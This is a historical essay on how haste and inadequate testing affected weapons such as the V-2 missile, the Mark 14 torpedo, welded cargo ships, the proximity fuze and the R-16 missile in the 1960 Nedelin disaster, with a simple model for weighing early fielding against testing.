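1953 was not an entirely normal year, because Britain had been expanding its air force quickly in response to the Korean War. The American F-100 is a cleaner example because it entered service in 1954, after that war had ended. Over its career, accidents destroyed 889 F-100s and killed 324 pilots. In 1958, the worst year, accidents destroyed 116 aircraft and killed 47 pilots, although there was no major war.

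Even the F-100 faced schedule pressure. The Air Force began issuing it to squadrons in the autumn of 1954, just after the test pilot George Welch died in one that went out of control in a high-speed dive. The Air Force grounded the fleet, and the manufacturer fitted a larger tail. The Cold War gave air forces a reason to hurry in peacetime too, so the post-war losses can't show how dangerous jets would have been without any haste. They do rule out wartime shortages and deadlines as the main source of early jets' dangers, because those had gone by 1958.

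## The V-2 missile, 1942 to 1945

Germany's V-2 ballistic missile had no pilot, so when one failed in flight, the Germans usually lost only the missile. The German army began firing it at cities in September 1944, before its engineers had fixed its worst fault, and fewer than four in ten of the missiles aimed at London or Antwerp hit the city. Neufeld (2020), in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, groups it with the Me 163 and Me 262 as weapons with overblown reputations. Much of the V-2's unreliability came from haste, but a dependable V-2 would still have made little difference to the war. More people probably died building the missiles than in the attacks.

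### How it flew

The V-2, which the army called the A-4, stood 14 metres tall and weighed about 12.5 tonnes, about 70 percent of which was propellant. It burned alcohol diluted with water in liquid oxygen. Gyroscopes sensed when the missile strayed from its planned path, and a simple computer corrected it by moving rudders on the fins and graphite vanes in the exhaust. The engine ran for up to 65 seconds. When the missile reached the right speed for its target, an instrument on board or a radio signal from the ground shut the engine off, and the missile coasted the rest of the way like an artillery shell. It could reach targets about 200 miles away and hit the ground at more than twice the speed of sound, so nobody heard it coming.

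The warhead weighed about a tonne. Sources often put the explosive inside at 910 kilograms, but a US Air Force history gives 1,650 pounds, or about 750 kilograms.

### Production before the design was settled

The first test launch, on 13 June 1942, failed because of a fault in the propellant feed, according to Spaceline's *History of Rocketry Chapter 4*. A second launch failed in August. The first success came on 3 October, when a missile flew about 125 miles and fell into the Baltic. Some accounts call this the fourth flight, apparently because the missile was number four. Eleven weeks later, on 22 December, Hitler signed the order for mass production. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, assumed that the final technical data would be ready by July 1943.

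According to an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare, production planners had aimed for 300 missiles a month by January 1944, but Gerhard Degenkolb, whom Speer had put in charge of production, moved the deadline up to October 1943. His committee also approved untried design changes without telling Walter Dornberger, the army officer who ran the programme. The article is a weak source, but the programme's later troubles fit its account. In September 1943 Wernher von Braun, the technical director, promised a government commission that development was practically complete, but in mid-1944 there was still no complete parts list.

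The missiles that had flown in tests contained many custom-made parts. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005), a dissertation on the V-2's engineers, describes an April 1944 meeting at which von Braun and the production engineer Albin Sawatzki agreed that one of their main problems was turning such parts into assemblies a factory could make in quantity. Two months earlier, von Braun had told his inspectors that the success of the whole project depended on how quickly test results led to changes on the production line. The factory was therefore building a missile whose design was still changing, much as Boeing did with the B-29, but with far less flight experience to draw on.

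Dornberger later blamed delays on the low priority that Hitler had given the programme. *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority*, a journal article, calls his account of the struggle for priority very influential but inaccurate. Petersen attributes the delay of several months in 1943 and 1944 to technical problems and to moving production after the Royal Air Force bombed Peenemünde, the development base on the Baltic coast, in August 1943.

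The British had guessed that Germany might use the missile before it was ready. In a wartime intelligence report, also quoted on Weapons and Warfare, the scientist R. V. Jones reasoned that German technicians would prefer to wait for a finished design, but that the rocket would come into use "in its premature form" if Hitler overruled them.

### Breaking up over Poland

Missiles fired from Peenemünde fell into the sea, so it was hard to see how their flights ended. After Peenemünde was bombed, the army moved many of its launches to an SS camp at Blizna, in occupied Poland, and from November 1943 fired missiles northward over land. By mid-March 1944, 26 launches from Blizna had succeeded, but only four of the missiles had reached the target area near Sarnaki, roughly 160 miles away, in a satisfactory state. That is 15 percent, although with so few launches the true rate could have been from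 about 4 to 35 percent. The main problem was that missiles broke up on the way down, which the engineers called air bursts.

The engineers first suspected too much pressure in the alcohol tank. After five months of firings they still had no firm explanation, and the launch crews were too far away to see what was happening. A general in the army's weapons office recommended posting observers in the target zone. In May or June 1944 Dornberger and von Braun set up a camp in the middle of it to watch the missiles arrive.

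According to Petersen, who relies here on Neufeld's history *The Rocket and the Reich*, V-2s broke up because they did not drop their empty bodies when the engine stopped, as many later missiles did. Nearly three tonnes of thin metal came back into the atmosphere with each warhead, and air friction heated the outer skin until it weakened and tore away. This was a common-mode failure, because every missile had the same skin and met much the same heat.

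The retrofit, nicknamed "tin trousers", was a metal sleeve that stiffened the forward part of the body. On 29 August 1944 Hitler ordered attacks to begin as soon as possible. The next day an SS battery received orders to test-fire eighty missiles fitted with the sleeve. On 7 September crews fired two missiles at Paris, and both crashed soon after launch. On 8 September one hit Paris and another hit London, where it killed three people. The offensive began while the army was still testing the remedy for the missile's most serious known fault.

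The tests showed that the sleeve made air bursts less likely. Petersen says that the engineers overcame the problem in late 1944. That may overstate their success, since heat during re-entry could still detonate the explosive despite the thick layer of glass wool around it.

Unlike programmes that cancelled tests, the V-2 programme fired 139 missiles at Blizna in eight months. That was far more live trials than the Mark 14 torpedo had before the war, and the Germans kept looking until they found the cause of the air bursts. Nobody had brought such a large object back through the atmosphere before, so a slower programme would probably have had air bursts too. The Germans were hasty in ordering thousands of missiles before anyone had seen how one came down.

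### How many arrived

Faults could stop a V-2 at every stage. Vibration opened electrical relays just after lift-off and cut the thrust. Badly shaped fuel pipes caused explosions at around 5,000 feet. Engineers fixed both during development, but missiles kept failing in service.

The Germans fired about 3,170 V-2s in combat, a little over half of the roughly 6,000 they built. The British counted those that came down on their side of the North Sea, so the losses are easiest to trace there.

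| Group of missiles | Number | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful launches from Blizna, to mid-March 1944 | 26 | 4 reached the target area | 15 percent |
| Fired at Britain | 1,402 | 1,054 came down on land in Britain | 75 percent |
| Fired at London (included above) | 1,358 | 517 hit London | 38 percent |
| Fired at Antwerp | 1,610 | 590 direct hits on the city | 37 percent |
| Fired at the Remagen bridge | 11 | None hit the bridge | 0 |

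About a quarter of the V-2s fired at Britain failed on the pad, on the way up or over the sea. Just over half of those that reached Britain came down outside London. Some of the direct hits on Antwerp may have been V-1 flying bombs rather than V-2s.

Petersen writes that nearly 2,200 missiles "rained down on London and Antwerp", about 1,100 more than the direct hits on the two cities in the table. He is probably including missiles that landed well outside the cities, since his figure is 74 percent of the 2,968 missiles that the Germans aimed at them.

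A V-2 could also miss its target without malfunctioning. Ignoring the height at which the engine stops, a ballistic missile's range is proportional to the square of its speed at that moment, so a 1 percent error in speed changes the range by about 2 percent, or four miles over a distance of 200 miles. At the same distance, a one-degree error in direction adds a sideways miss of about three and a half miles. Radio guide beams reduced the sideways error, but only about a fifth of the launches used them. In March 1945 a battery fired eleven V-2s without a beam at the captured Rhine bridge at Remagen. One landed 500 to 800 yards from the bridge, and another landed near Cologne, about 40 miles to the north.

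The London figures also reflect a deception. British intelligence used double agents to report that the missiles were overshooting the city by 10 to 20 miles, and the Germans shortened their aim. More than half of the missiles aimed at London fell short of it. Some of those would have missed anyway, and the counts don't show how many missed because of the deception.

### Mittelwerk

After the raid on Peenemünde, Hitler moved production underground. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, the move began on 28 August 1943, when the SS trucked 107 prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp to tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany, that had been used to store petroleum. The factory was named Mittelwerk, and the camp beside it became known as Dora.

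Thousands more prisoners followed. They widened the tunnels with explosives and hand tools, and carried in machinery. At first they slept underground, beside the blasting, with almost no sanitation. By March 1944 the SS had sent 17,000 people to Dora, and Petersen reports that 6,000 of them had died. The camp's SS doctor later testified that the pace of work was one of the main causes of exhaustion and accidents. The death rate fell in the spring, once the heaviest digging was over and the SS had built barracks outside. The factory made 253 missiles that May, and by the end of the month a large share of the deaths had already happened.

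Petersen estimates that perhaps 20,000 prisoners died across the whole camp complex. His figure includes prisoners whom the SS sent to die in other camps or murdered during the evacuation, and about 1,500 who died when the British bombed Nordhausen in April 1945. Not all of these deaths were connected to the V-2, because other weapons firms also moved into the tunnels and other prisoners worked on construction nearby. We Are The Mighty's *V-2 rocket weapon killed more of its builders than its targets*, a popular account, attributes half of the deaths to the V-2 and gives a total of 12,000 dead among all the forced labourers and prisoners in the programme.

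The usual estimate is that V-2 attacks killed about 9,000 civilians and soldiers. That may be high. V-2s killed 2,754 civilians in London, and V-1s and V-2s together killed 1,736 people in greater Antwerp, for a total of about half the estimate. Building the V-2 therefore probably killed more people than attacks with it did, though this depends on how many of the Dora deaths one attributes to the missile.

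Forced labour probably also made the missile less reliable, but nobody can say by how much. The first missiles came off the line on New Year's Eve 1943, and they were so flawed that they went back to the factory almost at once. Prisoners sabotaged some of the work by making weak welds or tightening nuts too much or too little. Managers had each part tested several times and made inspectors sign for what they passed, so that managers could trace a fault to the people responsible. Historians have not found any of the sabotage reports that factory staff later described, and without them we cannot estimate how many bad parts got through.

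Terror may have done as much harm to the missiles as sabotage. A Russian engineer imprisoned at Dora testified that German inspectors threatened to report poor work to a notoriously violent SS guard, and that prisoners were then beaten or taken away for good. Prisoners therefore had a strong reason to hide honest mistakes. Some civilian engineers asked the SS to reduce the death rate, but one explained that they did so because replacements took a long time to train.

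In February 1944, von Braun told inspectors that he would support anyone who rejected faulty parts, even if production fell behind, but would hold to account anyone who frivolously ignored the demands of production. Still, neither slave labour nor sabotage explains the air bursts, which became less common when engineers changed the design.

### What a reliable V-2 would have changed

According to an article on Weapons and Warfare, Karl Becker, the artillery officer who promoted the army's rockets in the early 1930s, believed that the sudden appearance of a radical new weapon could deal an enemy a stunning psychological blow. Even perfectly reliable V-2s would not have dealt such a blow. Each missile that hit London killed about five people, so if all 1,358 had hit, they would have killed roughly 7,200 people instead of 2,754. German bombing in 1940 and 1941 had killed more than 40,000 people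 in Britain without forcing it to make peace.

The total weight of the attack was also small. All the V-2s fired in combat carried about 3,200 tonnes of warheads, while the Royal Air Force dropped more than 4,800 tons of bombs on Dortmund in a single raid on 12 March 1945. A bomber could carry several tonnes on each of many raids, whereas a V-2 carried one tonne and could be used only once. The price of each missile fell from 100,000 Reichsmarks in January 1944 to 50,000 by the end of the war. A common estimate puts the combined cost of the V-1 and V-2 programmes at about US$500 million, which, relative to the size of Germany's economy, was nearly comparable to the cost of the American atomic bomb project.

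The best argument for the missile is that nothing could stop it in flight, whereas German bombers had little chance over Britain by 1944. That explains why Hitler wanted the V-2, and it also helped keep up morale at home. German History in Documents and Images' *Preparations for a Salvo Launch of V-2 Rockets in the So-Called Heidelager* says that the V-2 mattered more as propaganda than as a weapon, and that many Germans believed until the end that it and other new weapons would bring a last-minute victory.

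Fixing the air bursts earlier might have allowed the attacks to begin some months sooner, but production would still have limited them. The factory did not reach 600 to 700 missiles a month until September 1944, though Speer's deputy, Karl Otto Saur, had once planned for 2,000. Each launch also used nearly three tonnes of alcohol, whose supply depended on the potato harvest.

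## Was it rational to accept unreliable equipment?

The V-2's faults hardly affected the war, because even a reliable V-2 would have achieved little. Torpedoes and cargo ships mattered far more, so should the United States have held them back until they worked?

There are two arguments for issuing equipment to units before testing is complete. Delay also kills people, because units go on fighting without the weapon while they wait, and war exposes faults that no test range reproduces. Robert Watson-Watt, who led the development of British radar, advised giving the forces the third-best design because the second-best comes too late and the best never comes. Cushing similarly argues that nobody expects wartime equipment to last longer than the job requires.

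Withholding a weapon can do harm, as the defence of London in 1944 shows. The Allies had a new proximity fuze, which made an anti-aircraft shell explode as it passed near its target, but their military chiefs had forbidden its use wherever the enemy might recover an unexploded shell. They relented after V-1 flying bombs began to hit London in June. According to Howeth's *The Proximity Fuze* (1963), a chapter of a US Navy history, the defences destroyed 24 percent of the bombs they engaged in the first week and 79 percent in the last month of the 80-day campaign. Moving the guns to the coast also contributed to the improvement.

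On the other side, Matthews believes that a law requiring independent operational tests would have kept the Mark 14 torpedo from going to war with its three faults, though he grants that today's testers sometimes test too much. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, which mostly defends the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, calls the first two years of the war the torpedo's real test period, and a far more expensive one than prewar live shots would have been. Philip Morse and George Kimball, who led the Navy's wartime operations research, devoted a chapter of their textbook to controlled trials, partly because the cause of a result can seldom be isolated in combat.

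The torpedo's record supports Morse and Kimball's view. Rowland and Boyd report that some submarine captains claimed hits with more than 60 percent of their shots, while others with the same equipment in the same waters claimed fewer than 10 percent. Two fifths of attacks took place between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to judge a target's speed or see what a shot had done. The Navy learned from combat quite early that something was wrong, but it was much harder to work out from combat what the problem was.

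### A simple rule

Suppose units use a weapon equally often in every month of a war that lasts W months. If they get it at once, it works at a rate r0 until someone repairs it after F months, and then at a higher rate r1. If the service tests it first, units have nothing for T months and then a weapon that works at r1. The total results are:

- fielding first: r0 × F + r1 × (W − F)
- testing first: r1 × (W − T)

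Subtracting the second line from the first leaves r1 × T − (r1 − r0) × F. Fielding first therefore wins only if

T/F > 1 − r0/r1

The right-hand side is the share of proper performance that the faulty weapon lacks. If the weapon works half as well as it should and the repair takes ten months, the service loses the equivalent of five months' use. Testing first is then better if it takes less than five months. The length of the war doesn't affect the comparison as long as both the repair and the testing finish before the war ends.

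This version assumes that failures do no harm, but they often do. Suppose each failure does h times as much harm as a success does good. The net value of a use with reliability r is then r − h × (1 − r), which replaces r0 and r1 in the rule. If r0 is 0.25 and h is one third, the faulty weapon's net value is zero, so fielding it early gains nothing. If h is any larger, units are better off with no weapon.

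Forces waiting for a new weapon also usually have an older one. If the older weapon works at rate q, the condition for fielding the new one first becomes T/F > (r1 − r0)/(r1 − q). When the older weapon works as well as the faulty new one, fielding first is better only if testing would take longer than repair.

Skipping a weapon's tests is easiest to justify when a country expects to lose the war before they finish, since a tested weapon would arrive too late to matter. Germany was in roughly that position by late 1944. But the untested weapon must still do more good than harm, and the He 162 jet fighter almost certainly didn't, since accidents destroyed far more He 162s than the enemy did.

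### The torpedo

The Navy took 21 months to repair the Mark 14, so F is 21. Nobody recorded r0 or r1, so their ratio has to be assumed. If the faulty torpedo was a third as effective as the repaired one, the break-even testing time is 21 × (1 − 1/3), or 14 months. Testing first was the better choice if it would have taken less than that.

| Assumed r0/r1 | Testing first wins if it takes less than |
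|---|---|
| 1/10 | 18.9 months |
| 1/3 | 14 months |
| 1/2 | 10.5 months |
| 2/3 | 7 months |

One third is at least plausible. American submarines fired about 15,000 torpedoes in the war and sank some 5 million tons of Japanese shipping, or about 330 tons per torpedo. Off Luzon in the first weeks, they fired at least 96 and sank three ships. If those ships averaged 4,000 tons, which is a guess, that is 125 tons per torpedo, or 38 percent of the wartime average. Inexperienced captains must explain part of the gap, so the comparison makes the early torpedo look worse than it was. But the wartime average includes the months before the torpedo was repaired, so it understates how well the repaired torpedo performed.

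The repair also came in stages. Crews could correct for depth from August 1942, and Cox notes that aiming at oblique angles reduced duds before the Navy had a better firing pin. These partial fixes lower the break-even point below 14 months, though perhaps not by much, because Matthews says sinkings did not rise dramatically once the depth was right.

Would testing have taken less than 14 months? Almost certainly. Rear Admiral Lockwood's men needed two days and a fishing net to demonstrate the depth error. In 1943 a submarine put to sea with improved firing pins about a month after test shots at a cliff had exposed the contact fault. The magnetic exploder might have taken years to fix, but the Navy could simply have disconnected it, as it eventually did. Rowland and Boyd's history also has a useful comparison in the Mark 18, an electric torpedo that the Westinghouse company copied from a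 captured German one. The Bureau gave Westinghouse the job on 10 March 1942, and the fleet received the first Mark 18s in the middle of May 1943. That was 14 months for a whole new torpedo, and testing an existing one should have been quicker. (The Mark 18 still had teething troubles, including a tendency to run deep.)

Rowland and Boyd defend the Bureau by saying that the Mark 14 was getting better results than British or German torpedoes even before the Bureau fixed its depth fault. That is weak evidence because they concede elsewhere that the fleet's official hit reports were inaccurate. A fair comparison would also set the faulty Mark 14 against a repaired one.

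Other facts strengthen the case for testing. Submarines had an older torpedo, the Mark 10, which was slower and had a shorter range but used a simple contact exploder. Newer boats could carry it as a reserve weapon. If the Mark 10 did as well as a faulty Mark 14, the break-even point rises from 14 months to 21. There may not have been enough Mark 10s, but Mark 14s were scarce too. The rule also counts every month of waiting as a month of lost attacks, but a submarine force short of torpedoes could have saved its Mark 14s and fired them later, when they worked. Submarines in the Pacific fired about $8 million worth of torpedoes before Lockwood's net test.

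Holding back the main torpedo in December 1941, with the Japanese landing in the Philippines, would still have been very hard to defend at the time. But the Navy could have issued the Mark 14 and begun live tests in the same week. If those tests had taken six months and the retrofit another month, then with the same assumed ratio of one third, the Navy would have lost the equivalent of 7 × 2/3, or about 4.7 months of a working torpedo. It would have lost six months by testing first, and it actually lost 14. Fielding early was a reasonable decision, and most of the loss came from not testing afterwards. Testing before the war would have been better than any of these, since a delay doesn't matter when there are no enemy ships to sink.

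### The merchant ships

The same rule gives the opposite answer for welded cargo ships. Fractures sank only about 0.17 percent of them. If we assume it took 36 months to bring the problem under control, the break-even point is 36 × 0.0017, or about 0.06 months, so testing first would have been worthwhile only if it took less than about two days.

No reasonable change to the numbers reverses this conclusion. If every ship with a fracture of the most serious class had sunk, nearly 3 percent of the ships, the break-even point would still be only about a month. If every ship with any fracture had sunk, about 21 percent, it would be seven and a half months, which is less time than it took to do the research that explained the cracks.

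Submarines were a far greater danger to merchant ships than cracks. By the usual count, Axis submarines sank about 14.7 million gross tons of Allied and neutral shipping during the war, more than 6 million of it in 1942. The eight ships lost to fracture, at 7,000 to 10,000 tons each, totaled perhaps 70,000 tons, or half of one percent as much. In 1942, each month of delay in building replacements would have done far more harm than all the fractures did.

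The realistic alternative to welding ships was to keep riveting them, which was slower. If riveting yards could have built nine tenths as many ships, the break-even point under the older-weapon version of the rule would have been a little under three weeks. Waiting would have made sense only if riveting had been almost as fast as welding.

Accepting the ships was the right choice, but not every shortcut was sensible. Yards could probably have supervised their welders better without launching fewer ships, so the rule does not justify poor supervision. The builders also did not know the steel was brittle, so they could not have weighed the risk. They were partly lucky, and worse steel might have made their choice a disaster.

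### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that crews will trust a repaired weapon as if it had never failed, but they remember its failures. The Bureau had improved versions of the magnetic exploder by the autumn of 1943, but the fleet distrusted them and hardly used them. When the Mark 18 torpedo arrived in May of that year, submariners were suspicious of it too, and its use was voluntary for some months. It later became popular and made up at least 65 percent of the torpedoes submarines fired in the last six months of the war.

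If distrust leads crews to use the repaired weapon only a fraction c as much as they otherwise would, the service loses a further (1 − c) × (W − F) months. The Pacific war lasted 44 months, 23 of them after the Mark 14's repair. If distrust cut the torpedo's use by a tenth in those 23 months, the break-even point would rise from 14 months to 16.3. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* mentions losses that are harder to count, such as hundreds of hours of fruitless approaches to targets and discouraged captains who asked to be relieved of command.

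The faults also put submarine crews at greater risk. A torpedo that exploded early or failed to explode could alert an escort to the submarine's presence, and Matthews is sure that men died as a result, though nobody knows how many. Some torpedoes ran in circles, and in October 1944 a Mark 18 circled back and sank the Tang, the submarine that had fired it. Even a rare failure like this can outweigh many duds because it does so much harm (h in the rule).

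The rule also adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. The people who died when ships cracked had not decided to use the steel, and the extra ships mostly saved other people. At Dora, the V-2 factory's camp, prisoners died for a weapon meant to help their captors, and no calculation of military benefit can excuse that. The question is less simple for servicemen, who accept danger on orders, but they can still expect to hear about known faults.

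Telling users about a defect can also make the equipment work better. In January 1942 the Bureau warned the fleet that the old Mark 10 torpedo ran four feet deeper than its setting. Crews allowed for the error, and it caused no further trouble. For the Mark 14, the Bureau took about half a year after the first test results to issue a general warning, even though a warning takes very little effort and raises r0 immediately.

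### The proximity fuze

The Bureau of Ordnance also sponsored one of the fastest and best-tested weapons programmes of the war, the fuze that later helped to defend London. Before this fuze, gunners had to estimate how long a shell would take to reach an aircraft and set a timer, and a small error made the shell burst in the wrong place.

The proximity fuze contained a radio transmitter and receiver. As the shell neared an aircraft, reflected waves combined with the outgoing ones to produce a ripple. The ripple grew stronger until, about 70 feet from the target, it tripped an electronic switch and set off the shell. All this had to fit into a space the size of a pint milk bottle and survive the firing of the gun, which accelerated the shell at 20,000 times the force of gravity and spun it about 500 times a second.

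Work on the fuze began in August 1940 under the physicist Merle Tuve, at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. In one of the first tests, according to a National Academies memoir of one of the fuze's developers, the team fixed a radio tube to a lead sphere and dropped it from the top of a building to see whether it would survive the shock.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1941 | A complete fuze works at the end of its flight |
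| 29 January 1942 | 52 percent of a batch from a pilot production line go off near the water after a five-mile flight; the Bureau orders pilot production |
| April 1942 | Fuzes work against a full-sized aircraft target hung from a balloon |
| Later test, before August 1942 | 70 percent go off in a repeat of the January trial |
| 12 August 1942 | The cruiser Cleveland shoots down three radio-controlled aircraft |
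| September 1942 | Factories begin assembling production fuzes |
| 5 January 1943 | The cruiser Helena shoots down a Japanese bomber |

The Cleveland's firings were a full operational test because about nine tenths of her gunners were new recruits on their first ship and the target aircraft took evasive action. The Navy had set aside two days, but the guns destroyed all three targets early on the first day with four bursts. Howeth watched from aboard the ship.

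The Submarine Review says that the Bureau required a 50 percent success rate before the fuze could move from experiment to production. Howeth records the 52 percent result and the order that followed but no fixed requirement, so the 50 percent rule may be a later interpretation. A success rate is also a poor threshold without a minimum number of shots, since the magnetic torpedo exploder had scored 50 percent in 1926 on only two shots. If we assume that the January trial involved 50 shells, a score of 52 percent would put the true rate between about 38 and 66 percent, which is enough to show that the fuze basically worked.

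The safety limit was much stricter. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze*, an account by the laboratory that Tuve's group became, says that no more than one shell in a million was allowed to burst at the muzzle. To meet this limit, the fuze had a mercury switch that blocked detonation until the shell's spin drove the mercury out of the way. Inspectors spun samples of each day's switches to time them. If one shell in a thousand had burst at the gun, the roughly 9,100 that ships fired in 1943 would have included about nine such accidents, any of which could have killed the crew.

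Tuve set different standards for the two kinds of failure because their consequences were very different. A fuze that did not go off near an aircraft was about as bad for the gunners as an ordinary miss, but one that went off too soon could kill them. According to NavWeaps, Tuve told his staff that an 80 percent job was good enough, and that a barely passing grade would do but a failing one was fatal.

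Under the simplest form of the rule, the Navy should have sent the January 1942 fuze to sea at once. That fuze worked 52 percent of the time and the later one 70 percent, so waiting 11 months made sense only if fixing the early fuze in service would have taken more than about 43 months. But this calculation leaves out three things. First, the developers had not finished the safety devices, so early failures might have killed gunners. Second, the dry batteries often failed under the shock of firing and kept poorly aboard ship, so the fuze would have done worse in the Pacific than on a test range. Engineers replaced them with a battery that stayed inert until firing broke a glass capsule of liquid inside it. Third, ships still had time-fuzed shells, so they were not defenceless while they waited.

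The project also made use of much of the waiting time. The Crosley company ran a pilot production line while tests continued, and the contracts allowed for later design changes. When mass production began, the Navy flew a tenth of each day's fuzes to its proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia, for test firing. The team saved time on paperwork rather than testing. According to the National Academies memoir, Crosley wanted two weeks and seven approvals for a change that only required swapping one basket of parts for another on the assembly line.

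The proximity fuze did well in combat. In 1943 ships fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed shells and 27,200 time-fuzed ones, and the Navy credited the proximity fuze with 51 percent of the hits on aircraft. That is about three times the hit rate of time-fuzed shells. Ships may have saved the new shells for the best targets, which would exaggerate the fuze's advantage.

Developing the proximity fuze quickly while still testing it was expensive. Johns Hopkins APL says that Tuve's group had five companies start making the rugged radio tubes, and only one reached the quantity and quality the programme needed. Another had made two million tubes when the group stopped its production because the tubes performed poorly. Factories built more than 22 million fuzes by August 1945 for about $1 billion, and NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* reports that the work took up about a quarter of American electronics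 manufacturing capacity. A poorer country could not have run so many attempts at once.

Money can't be the whole explanation, because a few dozen live torpedo shots would have cost the Bureau well under a million dollars. In *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, the naval historian Allard credits the fuze's success to the way the programme was organised. One group ran everything from research to testing and quality control, and its technical leaders could spend money without waiting for approval. In September 1941 Tuve demanded that experienced officers offer unprompted criticism, because civilians could not foresee every difficulty of a new weapon at sea.

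Allard also gives much of the credit to the Navy's habit of sending officers to study engineering and then moving them between shore posts and the fleet. That seems less convincing, because the Navy had also sent Ralph Christie, a submarine officer who helped develop the magnetic exploder, to study torpedoes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His training was much like that of the officers who worked with Tuve, but his exploder went 15 years without a live shot, while Tuve's fuze went back to the firing range every day.

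## The Nedelin catastrophe, October 1960

On 24 October 1960 a new Soviet missile, the R-16, blew up on its launch pad at Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan now called Baikonur, while engineers were preparing it for its first flight. About 90 people died, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet Strategic Missile Forces and chaired the commission in charge of the test. The Soviet Union was at peace, and its officials were trying to launch the missile in time for a public holiday.

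### Why the launch was early

The Soviet Union already had an intercontinental missile, the R-7, which had launched the first satellite in 1957. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away at ordinary temperatures, so crews could not keep it fuelled. O. S. Boltenko, a veteran of the range, writes in an account for the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute that an improved version, the R-7A, took more than 20 hours to prepare. The R-7 also needed a network of ground stations to guide it. It saw only limited service as a weapon, according to The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion*.

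Mikhail Yangel's design bureau in Dnepropetrovsk, Ukraine, built the R-16 to replace it. The R-16's propellants stayed liquid without cooling, so it could stand fuelled and ready for long periods, and it was compact enough for an underground silo. Yangel also had a personal rivalry with Sergei Korolev, who had designed the R-7 and was working on a competing missile, the R-9. According to *Challenge to Apollo*, a NASA history of the Soviet space programme, by 1959 Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had come to regard Yangel rather than Korolev as the country's best rocket builder.

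The evidence that Nedelin moved the launch forward comes from Boris Chertok, a senior engineer under Korolev. According to his memoir, as summarised in Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), work on the R-16 was ahead of schedule, with a first launch due in July 1961, when Nedelin decided to launch before 7 November 1960, the 43rd anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Chertok worked for a rival bureau, so he may have been a harsh judge. But RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, which draws on range veterans' memoirs and released documents, also describes the launch as a holiday present that Nedelin and Yangel hoped to give Khrushchev.

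Khrushchev's part is less certain. Boltenko writes that Nedelin reported to him every day. Eyewitnesses remember at least two calls from the Kremlin on 24 October asking when the missile would fly, and Khrushchev may have made them himself. None of these accounts quotes an order from him to launch by the anniversary. Accounts of Yangel also differ. *Nedelin Disaster*, an article on the website Aerospaceweb, reports that he agreed only reluctantly to deliver the first missile early. According to RussianSpaceWeb, he was impatient to show Khrushchev what he could do. Either way, he authorised the delivery in September with many technical problems unsolved.

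### 23 October: the decision to repair a fuelled missile

The missile reached Tyuratam on 26 September. Engineers tested it from morning until late at night, and then factory workers modified it. By 23 October it was on the pad, loaded with more than 120 tonnes of propellant. The fuel was a hydrazine compound, and the oxidiser was a mixture of nitric acid and nitrogen tetroxide. Like the propellants of the Me 163 rocket fighter, the two liquids ignite on contact, and both are toxic and corrosive.

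Thin membranes in the pipes kept the propellants out of the engines. Shortly before launch, small explosive charges would burst the membranes. The crew had no instrument to show whether a membrane had burst, so technicians climbed into the dark tail compartment and listened.

At about 6 p.m., an hour before the planned launch, the crew sent the command to burst the oxidiser membranes in the second stage. Because of faults in the control panel, the fuel membranes in the first stage burst instead. A few minutes later, the charges on the valves of a first-stage engine fired without a command, and the missile's power distributor failed. Inspectors found melted insulation and a short circuit. The missile was also leaking fuel at more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers considered acceptable as long as soldiers from a chemical unit could contain it.

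With the membranes gone, the propellant began to attack the engine seals. The missile could now stand fuelled for only about one day, according to Boltenko, or two, according to RussianSpaceWeb. If drained, it would have to go back to the factory, and Boltenko says preparing a second missile would have taken at least a month. A launch in late November would have missed the anniversary by more than two weeks.

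According to *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a rocketry forum post by Lorenzo von Matterhorn that relays Chertok's memoir, Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov, a department chief at the range, advised draining the missile and returning it. General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the range, later said that his team had proposed the same thing. Draining the missile would have been awkward and perhaps dangerous, because nobody had written a procedure for draining an R-16. Nedelin refused. In Chertok's account, he said, "We'll modify the missile on the launch pad. The nation is waiting for us!" The official list of people injured the next day includes an S. D. Titov, also a lieutenant colonel and department chief.

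### 24 October: the fire

The next day technicians kept working on the fuelled missile, replacing the power distributor and the spent charges. Safety rules required all non-essential people to leave the pad when fuelling began, but about 150 people had stayed on the 23rd, including Nedelin and Yangel. After another half-hour delay, Nedelin had himself driven to the pad from the commission's viewing platform 800 metres away and sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the missile. His subordinates followed him. Gerchik and the officer running the R-16 tests could not bring themselves to order their commander away. By Chertok's account, when General Andrei Sokolov, who headed the military's missile research institute, suggested moving back, Nedelin called him a coward, and Sokolov left for Moscow.

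By evening about 250 people were near the missile. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Yevgeny Ostashev, tested Korolev's missiles and had no part in this launch. He had come to get Nedelin's signature on some paperwork and died there.

A sequencer sent commands to the missile's systems in a fixed order during flight. Earlier tests had left it in its post-launch position, and the crew had to return it to zero before launch. At 18:45, about 30 minutes before the planned launch, someone in the control bunker reset it. On its way back to zero, the sequencer passed the step that opened the starting valve of the second-stage engine, a command intended as a backup in flight. The engine lit, and its flame burned through the first-stage tanks directly below.

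The fireball was up to 120 metres across. A camera filmed people running with their clothes on fire. A fence surrounded the pad, and melting tar trapped some of those who ran. Others jumped into pits around the pad and suffocated in the fumes. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette. One of the engineers with him had hoped to use the break to persuade him to delay the launch again.

### The safeguards

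Several barriers should have kept the sequencer from starting an engine. The second-stage membranes would have held the propellants back, but technicians had burst them by hand about an hour earlier, using separate batteries because they no longer trusted the control panel. The missile's own batteries should have been off until the sequencer was at zero, but the crew had already connected them, possibly because they worried about how the batteries would work in the cold. Earlier operations had also removed the interlocks protecting the second-stage engine, which are circuits that block a command until it is safe.

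The commission had approved the reset that afternoon without considering that the batteries would be live, according to Boltenko. By one account, the only draft of the missile's wiring diagram was missing because guards had refused pad access to the engineer carrying it.

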